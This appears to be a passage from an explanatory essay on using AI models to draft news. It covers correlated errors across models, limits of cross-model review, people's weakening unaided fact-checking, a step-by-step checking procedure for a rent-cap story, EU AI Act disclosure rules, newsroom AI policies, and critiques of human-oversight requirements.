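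Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine worth about as much as 2.2 independent judges, and the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a majority often outvoted the correct answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

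*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from an experiment with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not reliably beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than the original. Song also could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

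A second model that has the source is therefore useful for finding sentences that a person should check. Its agreement with the draft is weak evidence that the draft is right, so a publisher shouldn't let the model approve text for publication. These tests also don't cover slant, which models from different companies often share.

### What happens to people's own skill

Help with checking might also make people worse at checking alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, an MIT Media Lab study, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

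The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When people then judged new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The fall came almost entirely from fake items. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started, but the baseline was the unaided test at the end of the first session, after people had used the chatbot.

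Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, fell less. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall reflects short-term dependence or tiredness after using the chatbot, and that participants partly recovered between sessions. The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline. The results are good evidence that the chatbot taught people little, but weaker evidence that it damaged their skill.

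Before the study, the researchers removed the six items that their system misjudged, so participants practised with a nearly faultless assistant. An editor's tools are less reliable, and noticing their mistakes might keep her sharper. About a quarter of participants felt they were improving, which suggests that a newsroom should measure how well staff check text without AI instead of asking them.

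### Checking a 600-word draft

Suppose the model's draft about the rent cap contains 12 factual claims: two quotations, two statements about what the ordinance covers, two summaries of people's views, four figures or dates, and two names with titles. The procedure below is a proposal, and its times are estimates. Someone other than the person who prompted the model should carry it out, preferably not the newsroom's most enthusiastic AI user.

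| Step | What the editor does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the draft | Lists who has a stake in the vote and what the story must answer | 3 |
| Two quotations | Finds the exact words in the recording | 8 |
| Two statements about the ordinance | Reads the clause and its exceptions | 6 |
| Two summaries of views | Compares each with what the person said | 4 |
| Four figures and dates | Compares them with the council's record | 4 |
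| Two names and titles | Looks them up on an official page | 1 |
| Slant and omission | Compares the draft's sources, and the space each gets, with her list; rereads the headline and opening | 8 |
| Missing source | Phones the tenants' union | 10 |
| Final read | Rechecks every sentence that has changed | 3 |

The editor checks the quotations first because an invented one does serious harm and the recording may take time to find. She checks the ordinance next because reviewers in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that required understanding a rule. Names are quick to check and can wait. The final read matters because Rosenbaum's quotations may have changed after someone had checked them. The editor also notes the source she used for each claim, which takes seconds and leaves a record that an edit history can't provide.

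The procedure takes 47 minutes, including 23 on the 12 claims. Irons and colleagues measured 46 seconds per answer. At that rate, 12 claims would take only nine minutes, but their participants already had the right article and never had to find a recording. The Quartz writer could have spent at most nine minutes on an entire article.

Whether the model still saves time depends on how fast the reporter writes. If she needs an hour to write 600 words and five minutes to instruct the model, it saves 55 minutes of drafting. Her own draft would also need checking, perhaps for 20 minutes, so checking the model's draft takes 27 minutes longer and the net saving is 28 minutes. If she writes at the pace of Padmakumar and He's participants, she needs only about 24 minutes for the article. The model then saves about 19 minutes of drafting, and the newsroom spends about eight minutes more overall.

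An editor in a hurry would probably drop the search for slant and the phone call, which together take 18 minutes. Without them, every sentence may be accurate but the text may still rely on the landlords' association and its allies.

### Remedies for sameness

The French news agency AFP tells its journalists to write the first draft themselves and let AI check it. *We tested out AFP's AI slop detection tips*, on the trade site JournalismUK, reports this advice from Sophie Nicholson, who leads innovation and AI projects at the agency. The advice fits the evidence on anchoring, because the draft already has the reporter's own choice of sources and order when the model contributes. It also fits the results for the self-driving car essays, whose meaning shifted far less when models corrected grammar than when they rewrote the text. However, the newsroom gives up most of the drafting time it hoped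 to save. Researchers have yet to compare human-first and AI-first drafting across many published articles, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Changing the prompt is easier, but the rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues tried only partly reduced the dominance of the most common idea. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. Someone then has to choose among the answers, and an editor who shares the usual taste for typical text may pick the same one as every other editor. In news, an unusual answer is also more likely to need checking.

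Wenger and Kenett found that models from different developers are similar, so using several may add little variety. A publisher also has to pay for each model and learn its faults.

Developers can change the training itself, as Skobelev and colleagues did for survey answers. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) rewarded rare, high-quality answers over common, low-quality ones, which raised the diversity of stories by 74.6% without a clear loss in quality ratings. But most publishers can't retrain the models they rent. More variety in invented stories also doesn't guarantee more variety in a news report's sources, because that still depends on what the reporter supplies.

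### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing but not ordinary news drafting, so Article 14 generally doesn't protect the editor of the rent story. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed it.

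Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they used AI. Publishers are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person also holds editorial responsibility for it. That person can be a company, so the exemption does not by itself require a named editor.

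The Act set Article 50 and most high-risk rules to start applying on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The proposal did not change the publishers' duty in Article 50(4). Because of these amendments, publishers should take their dates from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

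A voluntary code of practice specifies what counts as proof of review. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked publishers relying on the exemption to record who holds editorial responsibility, what staff and measures they assign to review, the date of approval and the version approved. Signatories' obligations depend on the final wording, but such records show only that someone approved the text, not that they checked any of its claims against a source. Most of the doctors in Biro's simulation could have supplied a name, a date and a final version for messages that still contained serious errors.

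The exemption also creates an incentive for hasty review, which removes the label just as a thorough review does but takes less time. A log of the source used for each claim would be better evidence of a thorough review, and the procedure for the rent story produces one with little extra work.

### What newsrooms require

Newsroom policies require human review but differ on whether a model may write the article. *We tested out AFP's AI slop detection tips* reports that AFP does not publish AI-generated articles or images. It uses AI for tasks such as translation and transcription, and a person reviews all content before publication. The agency has appointed 22 "AI ambassadors" in different countries to train colleagues.

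JournalismUK itself takes a looser approach. For that same article, it had its AI assistant write the first draft from a transcript of the event, against Nicholson's advice. An editor then revised the text heavily, and JournalismUK told readers which half was mostly AI-generated.

*The New York Times* allows some use of AI and requires editors to review material produced with it. In 2023, the Associated Press told staff to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. That instruction is more useful than a general call for review, because journalists already know to confirm an unvetted source's claims elsewhere. If the *Times* reporter had treated the tool's quotation from Poilievre that way, she would have checked it against the video.

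AFP's ban on AI articles reduces the amount of machine text to check, while the other policies depend more on how well people check it. Neither approach comes with published figures on how many errors editors catch.

### Whether human review excuses a flawed system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human review makes flawed systems easier to adopt and shifts responsibility from the institutions that chose them to the people overseeing them. Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the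 public or its representatives approve it.

He was writing about the state, which can deny someone bail or benefits and is harder to avoid than a newspaper. His argument still applies to a publisher that doubles its output, keeps the same number of editors and tells readers that a person reviews everything. The review makes the arrangement look safe, and if an invented quotation gets through, the editor takes the blame even though her managers set her workload.

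The usual reply is that accountability needs a named person. The council member whose words a model invented must be able to complain to someone who can correct the article, and a model can't handle her complaint or be held responsible. When *Elle* in Belgium ran AI-generated articles under the names of journalists who did not exist, readers had nobody to ask about them. Naming an editor is therefore worthwhile even if she misses half the errors.

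But this reply defends holding someone responsible after publication, while Green objects to the claim that review prevents errors. A publisher can accept both points by naming an editor, giving her the time and authority to stop a story, and testing her desk with planted errors before relying on its review. If the desk misses most of them, the managers who chose the system should answer for that, and the publisher should run fewer machine-written articles or hire more people to check them.
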